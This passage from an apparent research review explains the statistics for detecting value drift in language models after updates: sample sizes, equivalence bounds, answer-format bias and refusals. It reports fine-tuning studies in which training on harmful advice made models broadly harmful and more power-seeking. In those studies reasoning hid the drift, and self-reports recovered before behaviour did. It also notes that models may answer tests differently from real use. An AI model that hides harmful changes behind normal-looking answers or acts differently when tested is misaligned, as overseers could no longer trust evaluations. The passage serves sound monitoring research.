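A null test also covers only the conditions it was run under. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different rented servers, its score varied by up to about 3 points. In one comparison it fell by 2.8 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. Most of that fall disappeared when Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, such as misreadings of the question. A researcher who compares October's answers with those saved in June should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one, if the provider still offers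 it. If not, repeats of an unchanged model several weeks apart, like Huang's, are a better null test than two samples from the same afternoon.

Kaplan also attributed 2% to 16% of the variance of a comparison to the model that labelled the answers, and 73% to 96% to the tested models' own randomness. A perfect labeller would therefore reduce the standard error by at most 8% (1 − √0.84), and about 19% more items would achieve the same reduction. Kaplan estimated the labeller's share by labelling the same replies twice, so the estimate leaves out the labeller's consistent mistakes, which cancel in the comparison if they affect both versions equally.

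### From the error to a number of items

The standard error of the measured difference shrinks with the square root of the number of items, and the minimum detectable change shrinks with it, so

items needed = current items × (current minimum / desired minimum)²

If 30 items can detect a change of 8 points, detecting a change of 5 points takes 30 × (8/5)² ≈ 77 items. The table applies this calculation to Kaplan's self-interest comparisons that showed little or no drift.

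| Comparison | Aligned answers | Minimum detectable change | Items needed for 5 points | Items needed for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | about 95% | 3.2 points | 12 | 77 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, correct advice against unmodified | about 85% | 6.5 | 51 | 317 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against correct advice | about 85% | 8.0 | 77 | 480 |
| Llama, prudent financial against correct medical advice | about 63% | 8.3 | 83 | 517 |
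| Llama, correct medical advice against unmodified | about 63% | 10.8 | 140 | 875 |

A third test, which used 35 harmful requests without paraphrases, could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. By the same formula, it would need between 170 and 760 requests to detect a 5-point change.

At these figures, there is a one-in-five chance of missing a change of the stated size, and someone who monitors a model for safety may want a lower chance. Kaplan gives multipliers for the smallest detectable change of 1.16 for 90% power and 1.29 for 95%, so detecting the same change takes 35% and 66% more items, respectively.

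Researchers who have only one yes-or-no answer per item can use a simpler formula. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives it as

minimum detectable change = 2.80 × √(d/n)

where d is the share of items whose answers differ between the two runs and n is the number of items. If 35 of 200 answers differ, the minimum is 8.3 points. For an unchanged model, d is the disagreement rate in a retest, so test-retest agreement translates directly into the ability to detect drift. At the disagreement rates Huang found, 200 independent questions could detect a change of about 7.5 points in the GPT model and about 3 in a Claude model. The second figure is rough, because it assumes only about five changed answers.

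### What a result of "no change" rules out

When a measured difference is not significant, the true difference may be zero, or the question set may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence bound distinguishes the two cases. Kaplan defines it as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval of the comparison. The interval is 90% because claiming equivalence involves two tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each at the 5% level.

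| Comparison (self-interest) | Measured drift | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against correct advice | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Llama, prudent financial against correct medical advice | −1.4 | −6.4 to +3.4 | ±6.4 |
| Llama, correct medical advice against unmodified | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

The three measured drifts are similar and none is statistically significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a drift of 5 points. The Llama results are compatible with a fall large enough to matter.

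The minimum detectable change describes a study's design before data collection, while the equivalence bound describes its result. They lead to similar sample sizes. At 80% power, a study needs about 9% more items to show that an unchanged model has drifted by less than 5 points than to detect a real drift of 5 points.

Researchers should choose the acceptable range before they see the data, since afterwards anyone can find a range wide enough to make a result look reassuring. Kaplan acknowledges choosing the 5-point reference afterwards. In an earlier study of output quality, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan fixed the range in advance at ±0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The paired scores in that study had a standard deviation of 0.84, so 220 prompts gave a 95% interval of ±0.11 points, and an interval of ±0.05 would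 have taken about 1,100.

The earlier study also sampled the unmodified model twice per prompt and compared every altered version with the average of the two, because with a single baseline sample, an unusually poor baseline answer had made all the altered versions look better. This can also happen when a monitor compares several updates with one stored baseline. If the baseline has four times as many repeats as each later run, the sampling error of every comparison falls by about 21%, and the researcher needs to run the extra repeats only once.

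### Choosing the items

The question set can detect a change of 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning, mostly because saturation reduces the random variation in the model's answers. Saturation also shrinks any real shift, so this low threshold doesn't necessarily make Qwen with reasoning the easiest model to monitor.

Log-odds make the cases comparable. A fall from 95% to 91.8% lowers the log-odds by 0.53, and so does a fall from 85% to 77%. For Llama, a fall from 63% to 54.7% lowers them by 0.34. On this scale, the saturated case is no more precise than the others. The calculation is approximate because it assumes all items have the same rate.

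The same reasoning can guide the choice of items. Suppose an update lowers the log-odds of answering yes by 0.5 on every dilemma in a set.

| Yes rate before | Yes rate after | Fall in points | Answers needed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 12.2 | 250 each |
| 70% | 59% | 11.4 | 270 each |
| 90% | 85% | 5.5 | 580 each |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 5,000 each |

Evenly balanced dilemmas give the noisiest answers but are still the most efficient for detecting a change, because the shift in answers grows faster than the noise as the yes rate approaches 50%. Moving from a 70% yes rate to 50% gains little, so exact ties are unnecessary. Accepting yes rates between about 20% and 80% leaves plenty of room to choose dilemmas for their content.

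Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect silent changes to models in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They proved that as the temperature approaches 0, the sensitivity of a model's output to a small change in its weights shrinks to zero if one word is clearly the most likely, and grows without limit if two are tied. They looked for ties by sending short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produced different answers. They found at least one tie in 78% of the 131 commercial services they tested. With five such prompts, they could usually distinguish a model from a copy trained on a single extra example. Sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

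This method is good for detecting whether anything about a model has changed, but not whether its values have, because a harmless software update can change which way a tie breaks. Closely balanced dilemmas have the same problem to a lesser degree, so a shift in a single one is weak evidence that the model's values have changed. A shift in the same direction across many dilemmas that involve the same value is stronger evidence.

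Saturated items can still detect a collapse in a behaviour, though not a slight weakening. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, three compliant answers out of ten would occur by chance only about once in 9,000 sets of ten. Estimating small changes in rare behaviour takes many replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

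Choosing items based on a pilot run can make a model appear to drift when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers yes to every dilemma with probability 0.9, and a researcher asks each one ten times and keeps those with at most seven yes answers because they seem balanced. The selected dilemmas will average about 68% yes answers in the pilot, by chance, and about 90% when asked again, an apparent shift of 22 points. The researcher can avoid this by collecting a fresh baseline for the selected items and discarding the pilot answers.

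### Spending a fixed number of calls

A researcher with a fixed budget has to divide it between items, wordings and repeats, and also needs to ask every dilemma in both option orders. For a before-and-after comparison with m items, k wordings, two orders and n repeats, the variance of the measured change is

σ²(item)/m + σ²(wording)/(m × k) + 2 × σ²(noise)/(m × k × 2 × n)

Here σ(item) is how much the change varies from one dilemma to another, and σ(wording) is how much it varies between wordings of the same dilemma. In the earlier formula, both symbols described variation in a single score. The noise term is doubled because both versions contribute noise.

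Suppose the effect of an update has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across dilemmas and 10 points across wordings, and the noise in a single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.15. The researcher can make 2,400 calls per version.

| Items | Wordings | Orders | Repeats | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 11.7 points |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 |
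| 200 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.9 |

The noise term is the same in all five designs because it depends only on the total number of calls. The improvement from top to bottom comes entirely from more dilemmas and, to a lesser extent, more wordings. However, good dilemmas take time to write and check, and going from 200 to 400 dilemmas gains little.

The table treats the 20 or 200 dilemmas as a sample from a larger population of similar ones. If the question is only whether answers to these particular dilemmas have changed, the item and wording terms no longer count as error. Every design can then detect an average change of about 3.1 points, including the one with 20 dilemmas in a single wording. A fixed set can therefore show small changes in a model's answers to its own items even when it cannot support a claim about dilemmas in general.

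This distinction helps explain why two studies of evaluation noise seem to give opposite advice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divided the variance of a model's average score among its sources and used the result to plan how to allocate model calls. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%. The best plan was to use all 200 available questions before adding wordings. Asking every question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls.

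*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends averaging each question's score over repeated answers. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that noise from repeated answers was usually greater than noise from the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, the difference needed for significance was 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one with scores averaged over repeats.

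The two results are compatible. Messing estimated the score of a single model, where the mix of hard and easy questions strongly affects the average. Wang compared two models, where most of that effect cancels. A drift comparison is closer to Wang's case, because two versions of a model are probably even more alike than two different models. But a new item or wording also reduces repeat noise exactly as much as another repeat does, so repeats are the best use of calls only when no new items can be added, as is the case by design with a fixed reference set.

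Kaplan's results support this. When the model barely changed, the drift did not vary noticeably between items, and all the measurable noise came from the model's randomness and the labeller. Then 30 items with 31 answers each should do about as well as 77 items with 12 answers each, since both give about 930 answers. When the drift was large, it varied between items, and the correlation between answers to the same item multiplied the variance by up to three. Repeats are less useful in that case, but a large drift is also easy to detect.

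Wang and Messing worked mainly with tests of knowledge and skill, or with ratings of other models' output, so their percentages may not apply to moral dilemmas. Messing recommends running a small pilot for each application to estimate how much variance comes from each source. The prompt wordings need checking first, because one faulty version can distort the estimates. A fifth version of the MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which cut many answers short. Messing excluded it, but counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt to 70%.

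Items on the same subject can also shift together, as wordings of one dilemma do. For example, an update that alters how a model talks about euthanasia would produce correlated changes across the euthanasia dilemmas. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the correction for clustered data to whole subjects, using the correlation between the changes within a subject. In a knowledge test with about 859 questions per subject, the typical correlation was only 0.001, but this multiplied the number of questions needed by 1.88. For one pair of models, the factor was 31.5. If 100 dilemmas cover five subjects with 20 dilemmas each, and the changes within a subject correlate at 0.1, the factor is 2.9 and the battery gives about as much information as 34 independent dilemmas.

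### A questionnaire with three items per value

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has only three items for each value, which limits the precision of each value's score. If a model's rating of one item varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the minimum detectable change in one value's score is 2.80 × √(2 × 0.25/(3 × n)), where n is the number of repeats of each item in each measurement. This ignores the small effect of subtracting the overall mean.

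| Repeats of the questionnaire | Minimum detectable change, these three items | Minimum detectable change, the value in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 points | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes that an update's effect varies between possible items for the same value with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With three items, this adds an error of 0.3/√3, which only new portraits for the same value would reduce, not more repeats. The column still understates the smallest detectable change, because the multiplier of 2.80 assumes that the researcher knows this standard deviation, and three items give only a very rough estimate of it.

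Testing all 19 values at the 5% level can also produce false alarms. If the tests were independent, an unchanged model would show at least one significant change 62% of the time. Dividing the 5% threshold by 19 corrects for this but raises the multiplier from 2.80 to about 3.85, so keeping the same minimum detectable change requires 89% more items.

A single overall score would avoid the multiple tests, but it can hide a change in one disposition. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared an unmodified Qwen model with a version trained on harmful advice across seven dispositions. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new items for self-interest and oversight, the two dispositions that had moved most, and tested those together with the 35 harmful requests. Self-interest fell by 12 points on the new items. Some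 shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a measure because it showed a large effect. The same two steps would suit a value questionnaire, with a broad first pass to find values that may have moved and a second pass that tests only those values with new items.

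## When a changed score is not a changed value, and the reverse

With enough questions, a test can show that a model's score changed after an update. The model's values may still be the same, because the new version may just react differently to the wording, the answer format or the software around it. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare two countries using a translated questionnaire. Both comparisons require measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire relates scores to values in the same way for both groups or both versions of the model.

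### Offsets and slopes

The simplest relation between a score and a value is a straight line:

score = a + c × value + error

The offset, a, is a constant bias, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement. The slope, c, is how far the score moves when the value moves by one point. If an update leaves both alone, subtracting the old score from the new one removes the offset:

change in score = c × change in value + error

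If the update also changes the offset, the score difference includes that change, and the researcher sees drift even when the value hasn't changed. If the slope is near zero, the value can change a lot while the score barely changes, so the researcher misses it. Null tests don't reveal either problem, because they compare two samples from one version, which share the same offset and slope.

The model that labels the answers also affects the score. If it misses a constant share of the harmful answers, it shrinks every difference in the measured rate of harm. Kaplan's argument that a labeller's blind spots cancel in a comparison as long as they stay the same therefore holds only for errors that shift every score by the same amount. On 200 medical questions with known answers, Kaplan's classifier labelled all the correct answers safe but only 77% of the harmful ones harmful. If it missed the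 same share elsewhere, a measured rate of 54% harmful advice means a true rate of about 70%. Switching to a perfect classifier between two measurements would then raise the measured rate by about 16 points even if the tested model had not changed.

### Answer bias differs between releases

Format pulls like those Huang measured are offsets, and they differ a great deal between releases. With "yes" listed first and reasoning off, the pull was −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +0.07 for Claude Sonnet 5. If both models had an average stance of zero, Sonnet 4.5 would say yes 4.5% of the time when asked whether it approves of the greater-good action, and Sonnet 5 would say yes 53.5% of the time. A researcher would report a large move towards the greater good. Another researcher who asked whether the models oppose the action would see the same rise in "yes" answers and report an equally large move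 in the other direction.

The GPT models differ in how strongly they prefer to affirm whatever a question proposes, a bias that ordinary yes/no questions don't reveal. With reasoning off and the answers labeled A and B, this bias was +0.22 for GPT-5.4-mini, +0.10 for GPT-5.5 and +0.42 for GPT-5.6-Luna. These models differ in more than their release date, but people do replace one with another. If both models held the same stance, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-Luna would add 16 points to the approval rate in a test that uses A for yes.

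Huang concludes that no fixed correction, such as subtracting a bias measured once, can repair a score from a single format, because the mix of biases does not follow release date or model size. Changing the answer labels can even reverse the direction of an order effect within one model.

### A stance that stays at 0.4

A false alarm can be convincing, as this invented example shows. The old version of a model has a stance of 0.4 and a pull of 0.4 towards "yes". The table compares it with two possible new versions.

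| | Stance | Pull | "Do you approve?" Yes | "Do you oppose?" No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.4 | 0.4 | 90% | 50% |
| New version, only the pull changed | 0.4 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| New version, stance and pull changed | 0.2 | 0.6 | 90% | 30% |

A researcher who asks only about approval sees support fall from 90% to 70% when the pull disappears. With 100 independent answers from each version, the drop is more than 3.6 times its standard error, so it will almost certainly count as significant. Collecting more answers would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model's value changed. The old version would have passed a null test because its pull was 0.4 in both samples. Asking both questions solves the problem, since the average of the two columns is 70% before and after.

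In the last row, the same mechanism hides a real change. The stance has halved, but the stronger pull exactly offsets this, so the approval question gives 90% both times. A steady score in a single format is therefore no better evidence about values than a changed one.

### Other false alarms

Changes outside the model's weights can also shift a score. Kaplan's scores varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, which weakens some of the study's other results. Most of the versions trained on partly harmful advice were measured on different servers from the version they were compared with. The equivalence bound of ±2.9 points for the version trained on 75% harmful advice does not include this variation. Adding 3 points would widen the bound to about ±5.9, just outside the 5-point range that Kaplan uses as a reference.

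Scores can also shift when the software behind an unchanged model name changes, which may explain why the option-order pull of Claude Sonnet 4.6 halved. The researcher's own software can shift them too. Huang first questioned Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added its own context to each prompt, and later sent the questions directly. The two sets of stances correlated at only 0.70 and differed by an average of 0.335 per dilemma, on a scale from −1 to +1. A similar comparison of two routes for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found an average difference of just 0.055. Changing the client can therefore produce what looks like drift in one model but have little effect on another.

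Refusals change which items go into the score, as with the two vet dilemmas that Huang left out of the main analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning refused them in all 6,064 calls of Huang's yes/no battery, while GPT-5.6-Luna never refused. The new refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the reasoning setting. It refused none of 480 rating questions about these dilemmas with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but refused 471 to 479 with reasoning off or low.

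The two vet dilemmas also draw one-sided answers. When Huang had judge models classify free-text replies, the Claude judge refused to classify 294 replies to these dilemmas, and the GPT judge counted 291 of those as favouring the greater good. Suppose a model's stance is +1 on both vet dilemmas and averages 0 on the other 18. Its average over all 20 is 0.10, which falls to 0 if the model starts refusing those two. That change is more than ten times the largest retest change in Huang's two Claude models, even though the model's views on the other 18 dilemmas are the same. Researchers can prevent this by comparing only the items that both versions answered and reporting the refusal rate separately, since a new refusal may also matter. They also have to read the replies that software flags as refusals, because 118 of the 121 flagged from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were thoughtful answers that declined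 to put a moral question on a numerical scale.

Published items may enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat what people have written about a dilemma. This would change the score on those items without changing how the model handles a new case. There is little evidence that this has happened with moral dilemmas. Huang, whose dilemmas had nearly all been published before, calls exposure during training plausible but found no direct sign of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered ten additional dilemmas, and its format pulls on them were close to those on the original 20, so familiarity with the items probably doesn't cause the pulls. The comparison doesn't show whether familiarity affects the stances.

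### Drift that stays out of the answers

Kaplan's fine-tuned models are the clearest case of a real change that a reasonable test would have missed. Each version of Qwen was trained on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied. The table compares each version with one trained entirely on correct answers. The drift columns give the change in the percentage of answers that declined unneeded resources or influence, and the last two columns give the share of new medical questions that the model answered harmfully.

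| Harmful share of training | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At 75%, the same weights moved by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30.4 points with it off. Some of the gap comes from saturation, because reasoning raises every version's score and leaves less room for differences. With reasoning off, the share of aligned answers fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, a drop of 1.68 in log-odds. As a rough estimate, the same log-odds drop from the reasoning-on starting point of 96.6% would have ended at about 84%, a fall of 12 points. Saturation alone therefore doesn't explain why the fall was only 1.2 points.

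The figure of 30.4 is uncertain. In two later experiments, Kaplan set the reasoning budget to zero, which produces the same prompt as switching reasoning off, and measured drifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points at 75%. Both differ from 30.4 by more than the 3 points seen between servers, but all three figures are far above 1.2.

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In the experiment that began at 20.9 points, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift to 4.7, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning short. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the drift from 22.9 points to 14.9, though Kaplan treats this result as exploratory. One explanation is that the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning and mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the original safety training. The experiments don't show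 which explanation is correct.

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, the activations had moved 71% as far along the direction associated with power-seeking as they did in the version trained only on harmful advice. This supports the view that the reasoning model had changed even though its answers looked normal. But training on correct advice alone had moved the same measure about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers less aligned. Researchers can use such a measurement to detect that a model has changed, but they need to compare it with a harmless version to show that the change is bad.

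Reporting "no drift" from the reasoning-on result is accurate if the model always reasons in use, because its behaviour in that setting hardly changed. It is wrong about the model in general, because an operator can shorten the reasoning or turn it off to save money. A model may also skip reasoning at a low setting, as GPT-5.6-Luna did in 60.5% of Huang's calls. If the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful advice went from always reasoning to reasoning in only 40% of calls, its score would fall by about 23 points with no change to its weights, compared with about 5 points for the version trained on correct advice.

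Discarding unfinished answers can also hide drift. On 30% of questions, the Qwen version fine-tuned on correct advice reached its token limit while still reasoning. The rate was 40% for the version fine-tuned only on harmful advice. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. Later results suggested that the longest stretches of reasoning showed more drift, so discarding them probably hid some of it.

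A model that recognises a test may answer it differently from a real request, and value questionnaires look very much like tests. Judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but answers to the more test-like questions drifted neither more nor less than answers to the others.

### What the drift studies measured

Several studies have reported that models' values or behaviour changed over time, but not all of them measured how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan says the closest thing to a published null test is an early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version twice, and its answers differed on 2.8% or 7.0% of questions. With 500 questions, those rates give minimum detectable changes of about 2 and 3 points, so the large changes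 can't be retest noise. But a retest doesn't show whether the versions differed in how they handled the tasks themselves or in how the question format affected them.

Kaplan mentions two studies from 2026 and notes that neither states how small a change it could detect. Naser traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. The shifts in answer bias that Huang found between releases can affect such comparisons, and only crossed formats can rule them out. Kirgis and co-authors tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one model name that the provider can point at updated versions. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A reversal can be as small as a move from 52% helpful to 48%. Long conversations differ from one another even when the model doesn't change, so a researcher needs to know how much the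 balance varies between two sets of conversations collected in the same week.

"Drift" can also mean a difference between models. Kirgis's 2025 preprint, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compares the ratings that 21 models and a sample of Americans gave to 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They rated loyalty and authority violations as less serious, and care, fairness and liberty violations as more serious. A habit of picking low numbers would lower all the ratings, so it can't explain this pattern, but a habit of using the ends of the scale might explain part of it by making serious violations look more serious and mild ones milder. Kirgis averaged ten answers per question for most models but used only one answer format, with "not at all wrong" always listed first,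 so it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of the pattern comes from this habit and how much from different moral priorities.

Fine-tuning studies are useful here because the researchers know the model has changed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful. They then trained the same models on the correct answers. They trained other copies on insecure code and then on secure code. At each stage the models completed a revised 36-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, rating every statement ten times.

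Scores run from −0.5, the side of a foundation that the unmodified model favours when asked directly to describe itself, to +0.5, the opposite side, so a higher score doesn't mean a stronger foundation. On care, the average rose from −0.43 to +0.15 after the wrong trivia answers, a change of 0.58. The standard deviation was about 0.12, but it describes the spread of individual answers, not how far the average would move on a second run. Vaugrante and colleagues don't report a second run of the unmodified models, but with six statements for each foundation, noise of this size would move the difference by something like 0.07 or less, which is too little to explain the change.

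A change in how the model uses the scale might explain some of the change in scores. The largest trivia-trained model scored 0.24, 0.25 and 0.24 on authority, care and proportionality, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05. One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25 in this scoring, so the model seems to have given nearly the same rating to every statement about those foundations. Its answers about equality and purity varied far more, so it was not repeating one number throughout. Before the trivia training, the model scored +0.23 on both equality and purity, so its questionnaire answers already leaned away from its own self-description.

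The study's other measurements help interpret the care score. The figures below are averages over the three model sizes, and the first three columns of scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Models | Harmful replies | Harmful choices in hypothetical questions | Self-rated misalignment | Care score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.43 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.67 | +0.15 |
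| Then trained on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.47 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Then trained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.22 | −0.38 |

Training on wrong trivia answers moved all four measures towards harm, which is good evidence of a real change. After training on correct answers, the care score returned to its starting point or slightly beyond, but the replies were still far more harmful than at first. Training on insecure code also made replies more harmful, while the care score barely moved. Anyone who relied on the care questions would have missed the change in the code models and wrongly concluded that the trivia models had recovered.

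The harmfulness scores exaggerate the gap, because Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. But they scored the unmodified models the same way, so the ranking of the rows should hold. They conclude that a model's self-reports track its behaviour, and self-ratings did correlate with harmfulness at 0.79 across the 15 models. Even with a correlation of that size, some individual models' self-reports could recover before their behaviour does.

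### Checks that separate the explanations

Three checks can separate most of these explanations: crossing the answer formats, using a second instrument, and rerunning the old version on the same day as the new one.

| What has changed | Crossed formats | Second instrument | Old version, same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values | Stance moves | Moves in the same direction | Gives its old score |
| The answer bias | Pull moves, stance doesn't | Stays put if it avoids the format | Gives its old score |
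| The server, client software or scorer | Stance or pull can move | May move as well | Has moved too |
| The model's familiarity with the items | Stance moves | New items stay put | Gives its old score |
| The values, but reasoning hides it | Nothing moves | Same questions without reasoning move | Gives its old score |

Crossing formats need not require extra calls. A researcher who planned 40 repeats of each dilemma can instead run ten in each of four formats, asking about approval or opposition with either "yes" or "no" listed first. But crossing cancels only the biases it covers. GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming shrank when Huang used a different pair of opposite questions, so a stance measured with either pair could still contain some bias that the other lacks.

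The second instrument should share as little as possible with the first. Free-text replies classified by another model work well because they involve no answer options. A second questionnaire with the same rating scale is a weaker check, since a change in how the model uses the scale would affect both. For a reasoning model, the easiest addition is to repeat the same questions with reasoning switched off, or at its shortest setting if the provider doesn't allow switching it off.

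Of the three checks, only rerunning the old version exposes changes in the researcher's own setup, and it is often impossible because providers retire models. The researcher can instead rerun an open model that is stored and run locally. If its score changes between June and October, the client software, the scorer or some other part of the procedure must have changed. If its score stays the same, the setup probably hasn't changed, but the provider's servers could still have, since the local model doesn't use them.
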